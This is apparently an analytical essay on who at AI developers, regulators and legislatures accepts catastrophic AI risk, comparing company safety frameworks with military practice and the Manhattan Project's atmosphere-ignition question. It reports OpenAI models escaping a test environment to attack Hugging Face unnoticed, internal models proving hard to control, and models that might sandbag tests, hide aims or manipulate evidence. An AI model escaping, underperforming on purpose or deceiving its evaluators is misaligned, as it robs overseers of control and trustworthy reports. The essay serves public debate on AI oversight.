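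The table that Wisakanto and colleagues propose is more stable. For extinction, a hundredfold change in likelihood moves the score by only one level as long as the chance stays above 1 in 100 million. A 5 percent chance scores 9, and a chance 100 times lower scores 8. But developers who actually made extinction a hundred times less likely would also see the score fall by only one level. Assessors keep the highest score from any scenario, so lower-scoring scenarios don't reduce the result, but several similar high-scoring ones don't increase it either. The workbook that implements the method was still in initial user testing in 2025, and its scores aren't tied to particular officials responsible for accepting the risk.

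The extended numerical limits would give the most stable answer. Even a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction per year is about 800,000 times the loosest limit in the table above, so a hundredfold error in either direction would not change the result. To meet that limit with a hundredfold margin, a developer would have to show that the yearly chance was below about 1 in 800 trillion.

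## Who accepts catastrophic risk at AI developers today?

AI developers decide for themselves whether the risk from their models is acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for making this decision, usually called a *safety framework*. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI make the final decision in most cases, while an internal body decides at Google DeepMind. European and Californian laws require such companies to write down their rules, but no outside official has to approve the risk before a company trains, uses or releases a model.

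### Who decides at each company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a *risk report* every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, company experts draft the report and other staff criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead.

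Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if a *marginal risk* argument plays a major role in the decision. The argument is that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate can approve or reject these recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the group also assesses residual risk and advises whether a model is safe enough to release.

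Google DeepMind's rule is less specific. Under its February 2025 framework, the company makes a model that has reached a *critical capability level* generally available only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" has found the model's safety case adequate (quoted in Collman, Rogero and Brewer, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, 2025). A critical capability level is an ability that could lead to severe harm without extra safeguards. The company has named its AGI Safety Council as an example of such a governance body. In September 2025, it extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

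| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | A corporate governance body |
| Who advises | Company experts, other staff and sometimes outside reviewers | Safety Advisory Group | The staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who can overrule | Board and trust, whose approval is necessary when marginal risk plays a major role | Board of directors | Nobody named in the rule |
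| Does the decision cover training? | Yes, as part of development plans | Only for models that reach the top danger level, Critical | No, the review comes after training |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, for models that pose significantly more risk than earlier ones | Yes, for agents that are a substantial advance | Yes, for large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research |

### How the companies compare with the military

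| | US military | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named authority | Yes, and more senior for higher risks | Yes, two people | Yes, one person | A type of body |
| Independence from schedule | No | No, except for the trust | No, except for the board's outside members | Unclear |
| Concurrence of those exposed | For Serious and High risks | No | No | No |
| Acceptance before exposure | Always | Before release; the full report on an internal model can come later | Before release; during development only at the Critical level | Before general release and some internal use |
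| Renewal | When the system or its known risk changes | Every three to six months, and for much more capable models | When a model or its use changes significantly | For each model that reaches a critical level |

In the military, accepting a higher risk requires a more senior official. At the AI companies, the same people normally decide whether to accept a risk, regardless of its size. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk is a partial exception, but whether it requires the board's approval depends on the argument the executives use, not on how large the risk is. They could accept a very large risk without the board's approval if they believed the benefits justified it.

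None of the companies asks the people who would be harmed to agree to the risk. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously. This gives some of the people closest to the models a way to object, but it doesn't let them veto a decision.

The Department of Defense lets a risk acceptance last for decades without renewal if nothing changes, whereas Anthropic has to reassess its models within six months. Anthropic also has to disclose noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described in its previous report.

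The timing of the first risk acceptance matters more for a misaligned model than for a missile. A missile endangers few people until someone fuels it, but a misaligned model could do harm as soon as it can act inside the company, long before customers see it. Anthropic has a process for reviewing models before it uses them internally, but its policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. A later risk report examines whether the decision to use the model was reasonable. Executives may well have accepted the risk before anyone ran the model, but outsiders can check their reasoning only after people have been exposed to the risk.

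### An estimate just under the limit

Anthropic treats AI that speeds up AI research as a separate danger because it could bring all the other dangers sooner. The company considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it sees AI doubling the pace of progress, or expects it to, so that two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, if more computing power and better methods normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled pace would produce an 81-fold gain.

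In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its newest model had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but added that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the judgment was more subjective than it would have liked.

By August the estimate was very close to the limit. Anthropic's public risk report described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under double. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was more than double.

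METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly double would have been more informative than describing it as less than double.

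METR also studied Anthropic directly for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. The true speedup could therefore be above or below two.

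Anthropic changed its conclusion within weeks. In a filing for its public share sale, it first said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in its study, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not claim to have observed the doubling in its current models.

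This threshold matters less than a military risk level, which determines who must sign. When a model crosses Anthropic's threshold, the company must get a full outside review if it has withheld important parts of the risk report from the public. It also plans extra precautions, such as logging all critical AI development and searching the logs for signs of trouble. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the decision.

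The people who apply the threshold can also propose changes to it. Anthropic revised the definition on July 8, a week before the date of the models that METR discussed. Under the new wording, the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend would not show. The board must approve such changes in consultation with the trust, much as a military program needs formal approval to alter its risk matrix.

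### Likelihood in words

Anthropic expresses its estimates of misalignment risk mostly in words. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", meaning seriously harmful aims that affect a model's behavior in general and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such aims.

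The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what "very unlikely" means. If, for illustration, it means 2 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, the chance of harmful aims that the safeguards would not contain is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 percent. In the military standard's example bands, that probability is Occasional, and the risk is High. If "very unlikely" means 0.1 percent, the chance is 0.04 percent, which is Remote, and the risk is Serious. Anthropic believes the models also lack the ability to act covertly, which would lower both figures. The words are compatible with several risk levels, and in the military a different person would sign for each level.

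Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that their aims might change suddenly as they grow, and that they might recognize tests more often than it thinks. Its report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Any errors Claude finds are useful, but its approval is weak evidence, because a model with hidden aims would have a reason to approve. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, companies should consider whether it has manipulated the evidence.

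Outside reviewers have had limited independence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw much more for its study of research speed, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster.

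That is a reasonable concern, since a report that speeds up the whole field could increase the danger it describes. But the public must then take METR's word for much of the conclusion. The evaluators also have less influence than the Air Force specialists whose rating of the F-35 ejection seat obliged a general to sign, because no one at Anthropic has to act when METR disagrees.

### Decisions to hold models back

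Companies sometimes delay training or release to reduce risk. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the purpose as improving the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numerical parameters anyone would need to run a copy. No accident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

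Amodei made this decision about exposure before training began, which is earlier than Google DeepMind's rule would require. His decision shows that a chief executive with a strong commercial interest in speed can choose to slow down. But he could have decided not to delay without breaking any rule that Anthropic has published.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies how fast AI might develop, estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both assessments can be right, because a delay can set one company back while its rivals continue.

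OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August, after finding that the model's ability to attack computer systems had reached the Critical level. Its framework calls for safeguards during development at that level, so the company did roughly what its rules required. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives two reasons for concern: OpenAI had divided that team's work among senior staff by subject in July, so no single team saw all the risks together, and it has not disclosed who made the August decision.

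The July reorganization came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had noticed the escape for months. In military terms, no official had accepted this exposure, since nobody responsible knew about it.

Keeping a model inside the company does not remove this kind of danger. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether future models should stay internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe,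 and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

The report describes what employees think but doesn't measure the risk, so it can't show that either company accepted too much risk. It does show why deciding whether to release a model is not enough. If the models are too dangerous to release because they are hard to control, the company also needs someone to accept the risk of using them at all.

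### Who can overrule Anthropic's chief executive?

Anthropic set out who controls the company in its filing to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company they own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore can't force the company to release a model, even if a delay costs them money.

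The arrangement gives Anthropic's managers more freedom from schedule pressure than managers at most listed companies have. It doesn't make them independent, because Amodei is a co-founder and the founders own a lot of stock. The trustees are more like NASA's technical authority, which has no responsibility for cost or schedule. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company.

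But the trust has less direct power over risk than NASA's specialists, who must agree before NASA accepts a risk to human life. Anthropic's trustees normally learn of a decision after the executives have made it. Since April 2026, though, they have been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and the company needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. If they disagreed strongly with a decision, their main remedy would be to elect different directors, which would probably be too slow to stop a particular model.

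Investors can still apply pressure by selling their shares. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that the demand for profits after Anthropic's listing will test its commitment to put humanity's benefit first.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules on accepting risk. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include loss of control. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

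Under the code, a company must:

1. define in advance how it will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable, using measurable tiers;
2. include a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in its tests and safeguards;
3. continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable;
4. assign responsibility for managing the risks at every level of the organization.

On the fourth point, the code describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be sufficient. A committee of the board oversees the risks, executives are responsible for managing them, and at least one senior executive monitors the work without also running research or product development. The company then has someone partly independent of the schedule, but that person does not have to be the one who accepts the risk.

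The company still writes its own criteria and decides whether it has met them, but unlike under a purely voluntary framework, it has to answer to a regulator. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers apply to models on the European market, so they are a weak check on a model that an American company uses only internally.

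The law has already affected what companies write. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the European code and California's law. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new framework has sections on deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable and on who is responsible for managing it. It sets risk tiers for loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons.

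California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. It applies to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework, follow it, and explain how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The framework must cover the risk that a model used internally might get around human oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

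The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be. A company would comply if it published a framework that allowed a high level of risk and followed it. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, which is small for companies of this size.

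In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

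In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, but none had become law. The publication Transformer reported that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
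| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act would come closest to civil aviation, where a manufacturer needs the regulator's approval before airlines can carry passengers. The act would require approval for release, so it might not cover the danger from internal use. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be better placed to notice that danger, but most of that draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

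Amodei supports federal legislation with similar elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He wants states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but considers Anthropic's own safety standards still far from adequate.

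### How much risk is acceptable?

Neither the companies nor lawmakers have settled how much risk is too much. Ziosi and colleagues found that acceptance criteria differ between companies. In their frameworks, Anthropic asks whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Google DeepMind asks whether the safety case is adequate. The same model could pass one test and fail another, and none of the tests includes a number that an outsider could check.

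Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies rarely add their risks together. Clemens warned about the same mistake in long lists of hazards. Anthropic's policy now requires an overall risk assessment as well as one for each danger, which should make the company less likely to make this mistake.

A third finding was that safety margins are often missing. A margin means acting before a model reaches the dangerous level, in case tests have underestimated the model. Under its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic tried to provide a margin by testing models early enough to leave a sixfold buffer in effective computing power. It dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it could not reliably predict how large a buffer it needed. The company was honest about the science, but engineers usually respond to greater uncertainty with a larger margin.

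In a 2025 essay, Collman and colleagues examined the frameworks of five companies and found that none gave an acceptable level of residual risk or a process for estimating one. They consider these gaps a sign of unjustified confidence. The companies listed the dangers they could foresee and set up tests for each. Collman and colleagues object that such a list is not an estimate of the total risk, because it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. The essay is part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series but presents only their own views.

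They contrast this with mature industries, which assume they have probably missed something important. Oil companies, for example, investigate near misses partly to identify and document unknown risks, which managers must then reduce or formally accept. AI companies tended to write as if a test that found no dangerous ability had proved the ability was absent. But a test can show only that a model is at least as capable as its score indicates, and a model might deliberately do badly.

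Some of this criticism is out of date. Collman and colleagues faulted Anthropic for having no standards for training and for dropping its promise to plan for a pause, but the company has since delayed a training run. Its August report also discusses misalignment that the company might have failed to detect. The companies still don't state how likely a catastrophe would have to be for them to stop.

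Collman and colleagues want AI developers to publish numerical estimates of the risk, even if they are guesses, so that others can challenge them. Leveson's objection to invented probabilities applies here, and a company with a reason to continue could choose a low figure. Still, with a published estimate of 1 percent, the public would at least know how much risk the chief executive had accepted, which they can't know from the phrase "very unlikely".

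The companies have reasons for avoiding fixed limits. Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what its competitors did. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. Anthropic still commits to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

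In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of that change, Karnofsky (2026) expects some people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments. The old promise was less binding than many people had believed. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

Amodei adds that careful developers can influence the rest of the industry. If a company shows that a safety practice works, competitors may copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". He rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland disagrees that the risks could become very small so soon. The AI Futures Project thinks this would take many years of slower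 development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

The argument about competitors is strongest when a more careless company really would take a developer's place. But every company in the race can make this argument, and Koessler and colleagues had warned that each developer might excuse its own recklessness by pointing to the others'. Anthropic tries to guard against this by requiring the board and the trust to approve any decision in which the argument plays a major role. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that the new reports also let the company signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Anthropic's leaders could therefore publish that finding about the industry and still approve their own next model, whereas a military official who found a risk unacceptable could not accept it.

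## Can anyone accept a risk of human extinction on behalf of everyone?

A general has a stronger claim to accept a Serious risk than a chief executive has to approve a dangerous AI model. The general answers to an elected government, most of the people in danger serve in the same armed forces, and their representative has agreed to the risk. A military aircraft can still crash into the house of someone who never agreed to it, but that homeowner can claim compensation and vote against the government, and an inquiry can lead to new rules before the next flight.

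Most of these conditions fail when the possible mishap is human extinction and a company makes the decision.

| Condition | US military | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | The official answers to an elected government | Executives answer to a board and, in some places, to a regulator |
| People exposed | Mostly the government's own personnel | Everyone alive |
| Agreement | The user representative concurs with Serious and High risks | Nobody concurs on behalf of the public |
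| Remedy afterwards | Inquiries, compensation and new rules | None, because nobody would be left |

Consent greatly affects how much risk seems reasonable. According to the MIRI essay, NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, far more than a refinery would accept for its workers. Astronauts know the odds and choose to fly. Nobody could obtain the same consent from eight billion people, so some institution would have to agree for them. A government is a better candidate than a company, but even a unanimous US Congress would represent only about 4 percent of those exposed.

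### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

Scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, had to consider whether their work might kill everyone. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theoretical physicists at Berkeley in July 1942 to assess whether a bomb was feasible. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Hans Bethe, who was also there, described the discussion in a 1991 interview, which Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

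Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made the air hot enough, pairs of nitrogen nuclei could fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused as well. The reaction could then spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer also worried about the hydrogen in seawater.

Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan, where his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton, was on vacation, to tell him about the risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023) dates the trip to July 1943, but Bethe remembered it as part of the 1942 discussions, which fits the date of the Berkeley meeting better. Compton and Oppenheimer feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and they decided to continue the project while physicists worked out whether a bomb could ignite the air.

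Bethe did a first calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski then studied the problem in more detail, and Bethe said the physicists had settled it long before the first test, Trinity, on July 16, 1945. The best-known written analysis, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test. The government kept it secret until 1973.

The 1946 report compares the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose. Where the physics was uncertain, the three physicists chose the more dangerous assumption, such as treating every collision between nitrogen nuclei as a reaction. They still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at any temperature, mainly because fast-moving electrons radiate energy away and air is too transparent to trap it. A bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about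 57 meters in radius before the reaction had any chance of sustaining itself. That would require completely burning about 1,500 tonnes of nuclear material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

The report's last page leaves open a remote chance that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and calls for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) nevertheless considers that the report "fairly definitively" refuted the danger. Later studies at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, reached the same conclusion.

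### Who decided?

A handful of physicists dealt with the question among themselves, and by the morning of the test the decision to proceed depended on other concerns. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, worrying that a storm could wash fallout onto the surrounding area. They were also short of time, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the bomb worked.

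Enrico Fermi, another leading physicist, took bets that morning on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. Foresight Institute's *Nuclear Risks*, a set of notes on a talk by the former defense analyst Daniel Ellsberg, reports that Fermi was seriously worried and put the chance of a "miracle" at 10 percent. Bethe's account is the better evidence because he was there and the notes are secondhand.

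Ellsberg also told The Real News Network that no scientist had come forward to warn of the danger to life on earth. In Germany, Hitler himself learned of the danger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the memoir of Albert Speer, his armaments minister, who recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction would stop. Hitler was "plainly not delighted". Germany largely gave up on the bomb for practical reasons, so its decision is not an example of a government refusing the risk. According to Time, American legislators heard about the danger after the war, when Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

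Wartime secrecy explains much of this, but Compton was also willing to decide for other people. In 1942 he let Fermi build the world's first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that Compton knew a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster. He did not ask the university's president, and later explained that the president could only have said no. A user representative exists to prevent this, because officials have the most reason not to ask when they expect a refusal.

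### Where "three in a million" comes from

People who write about AI risk, including the MIRI engineer, often cite Compton's limit of three in a million as an established fact. The figure comes from an article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on March 8, 1959, almost 14 years after the test. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped if the chance of vaporizing the earth had turned out to be more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less".

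There are several reasons to doubt this account:

- **The calculation.** Kent found nothing in the 1946 report that resembles a probability, or from which anyone could derive one.
- **Bethe's objections.** After a 1975 article revived the figure, Bethe replied in print that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 2000 he told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.
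- **The interview.** Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus article, points out that many of Compton's quotations in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Ball wonders how much of the interview took place.
- **Compton's knowledge.** Bethe said that Compton had not seen the calculations and went on worrying after the physicists who did them had stopped.

Kent still thinks Compton probably said something of the kind, since he apparently never corrected the article in the three years between its publication and his death in 1962. Most likely, Compton gave a rough idea of how much risk he would have tolerated, and nobody ever calculated a probability to compare with it. The number has also changed in retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure.

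The figure is therefore a poor benchmark for AI. If it really was Compton's limit, it was one man's view of the risk he could accept for everyone, and for today's population it would mean 24,000 expected deaths. The physicists relied instead on well-understood physics to conclude that the hazard did not exist. No one has a comparable theory of what a superintelligent machine would do.

Timing also made their decision easier. Designing a bomb could not ignite the air, so Compton and Oppenheimer could let the work continue as long as they settled the question before the first explosion. A misaligned model, by contrast, might do harm during development.

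### Scientists who judged their own experiment

In 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a hypothetical kind of matter that would consume the earth. The laboratory itself chose the physicists who assessed the risk. They gave strong theoretical reasons why the collider could not do this. They also tried to put an upper limit on the risk, using the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the moon.

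One of these upper limits was about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life, though the true risk may well have been zero. The first version of the physicists' report said this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a number, and the physicists withdrew the remark. But Kent understood that the US government had authorized the experiments partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again after the revision.

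Another group calculated that the risk of extinction was at most 1 in 50 million, which meant up to 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. The head of a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population. Kent replied that nobody would have authorized an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The physicists knew the science, but they had no special expertise in deciding how much risk the public should tolerate. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, with experts who had no stake in the experiment taking part in the debate.

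### Should technologists set the limit?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a similar argument about AI. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to tolerate it. Engineers can estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but whether its electricity is worth those deaths depends on what people value. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's view that a technologist's role in a democracy ends once the risk has been quantified, and that it is a sign of an autocratic society when experts also decide whether to accept the risk.

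Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, conclude that AI companies and AI safety organizations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They object in particular to appeals to "speculative" existential risk. They say technologists combine those appeals with talk of an arms race against China to justify the rapid military use of unreliable systems that could kill soldiers and civilians now.

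That criticism applies well to anyone who argues that America must build dangerous AI quickly because the alternative is worse, but less well to people who want development to stop because they fear extinction. They agree with Khlaaf and Myers West that companies should not decide. If the public has the right to decide which risks to tolerate, it also has the right to decide how much caution an uncertain risk deserves, so calling the risk speculative does not settle the matter.

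Starr's distinction between two kinds of risk also shows why extinction needs separate treatment. *Individual risk* is now usually defined as one person's yearly chance of death, while *societal risk* is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit on individual risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction would just meet that limit, because each person's chance of dying from it would also be 1 in 10,000. Only a measure of societal risk distinguishes extinction from separate deaths at the same rate. Khlaaf and Myers West associate heavy reliance on societal risk with autocracies and armies, but note that democracies use both measures.

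### Moving the decision to a public authority

If companies should not accept the risk, a regulator could. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting limits, and one bill before Congress would require government approval before release. A regulator can employ specialists and see confidential evidence. But voters did not elect it, and it may depend heavily on the company it oversees, as happened with the 737 MAX.

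A legislature has a better claim than a regulator to decide what risk is tolerable, but it can't examine every model. Elected representatives could set the limit, and the regulator could check whether each system meets it. This would follow Starr's separation of measuring risk from deciding what is tolerable.

Neither authority would answer to people in other countries. An international body could represent more of the people at risk, and the MIRI engineer considers efforts to reach an international agreement the most cost-effective option. But the engineer wants that agreement to prevent superintelligence, not to appoint someone who can approve it.

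### The case that nobody may accept it

Some people think that no authority, however representative, may accept a substantial risk of extinction. Ordinary political decisions bind people who voted against them, but the losing side can usually campaign to reverse the decision later. Extinction would take that chance away from everyone. The MIRI engineer adds that mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety to the required level of confidence. If such an industry found a comparable risk in something already running, it would halt the operation at once, and its most senior experts would work on the problem until they all estimated the risk to be far lower.

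The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes close to this position. It has not become law. As Reason described it that November in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the act would outlaw superintelligent systems and any with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The article's title gives one of the main objections, that a ban broad enough to stop superintelligence early may also cover systems people already use. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

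A ban would not remove the need to accept some risk. The engineer doubts that even a ban and a huge investment in alignment research could bring the chance of extinction down to three in a million. Somebody could still build a dangerous system secretly, or wrongly decide that it had become safe to resume development. The argument is more convincing as a rule that a developer may not add to the risk of extinction until it can show that the addition is tiny.

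Kent considers the objection that such strict standards would make progress impossible, and replies that nobody should assume this before trying. Brookhaven, for example, could probably have greatly lowered its upper limits on the risk with more theoretical work and some cautious early experiments.

### What refusing would cost

Refusing the risk could also lead to deaths, because advanced AI might cure diseases that will kill people during the delay. Suppose a safe system would save five million lives a year. Counting only deaths among people now alive, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 1,600. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would refuse to wait, while someone who thinks it is 5 percent might accept a long delay if it made the system much safer.

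AI might also protect humanity from other dangers, such as pandemics or nuclear war. Some physicists made a related argument for the collider, that its risk was smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid. Kent rejects their argument because one danger does not excuse adding another, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. The argument for AI is stronger if AI would reduce the other dangers, but its supporters have to show that the reduction is larger than the risk they are adding.

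The hardest objection is that a country that refuses the risk still faces it if another goes ahead. This extends Anthropic's argument about careless competitors to countries. The case for racing depends on what the rival would do. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and a careless rival has a 5 percent chance. If the careful developer's success would make the rival give up, going ahead cuts the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent. If the rival would continue anyway, going ahead raises the total risk from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

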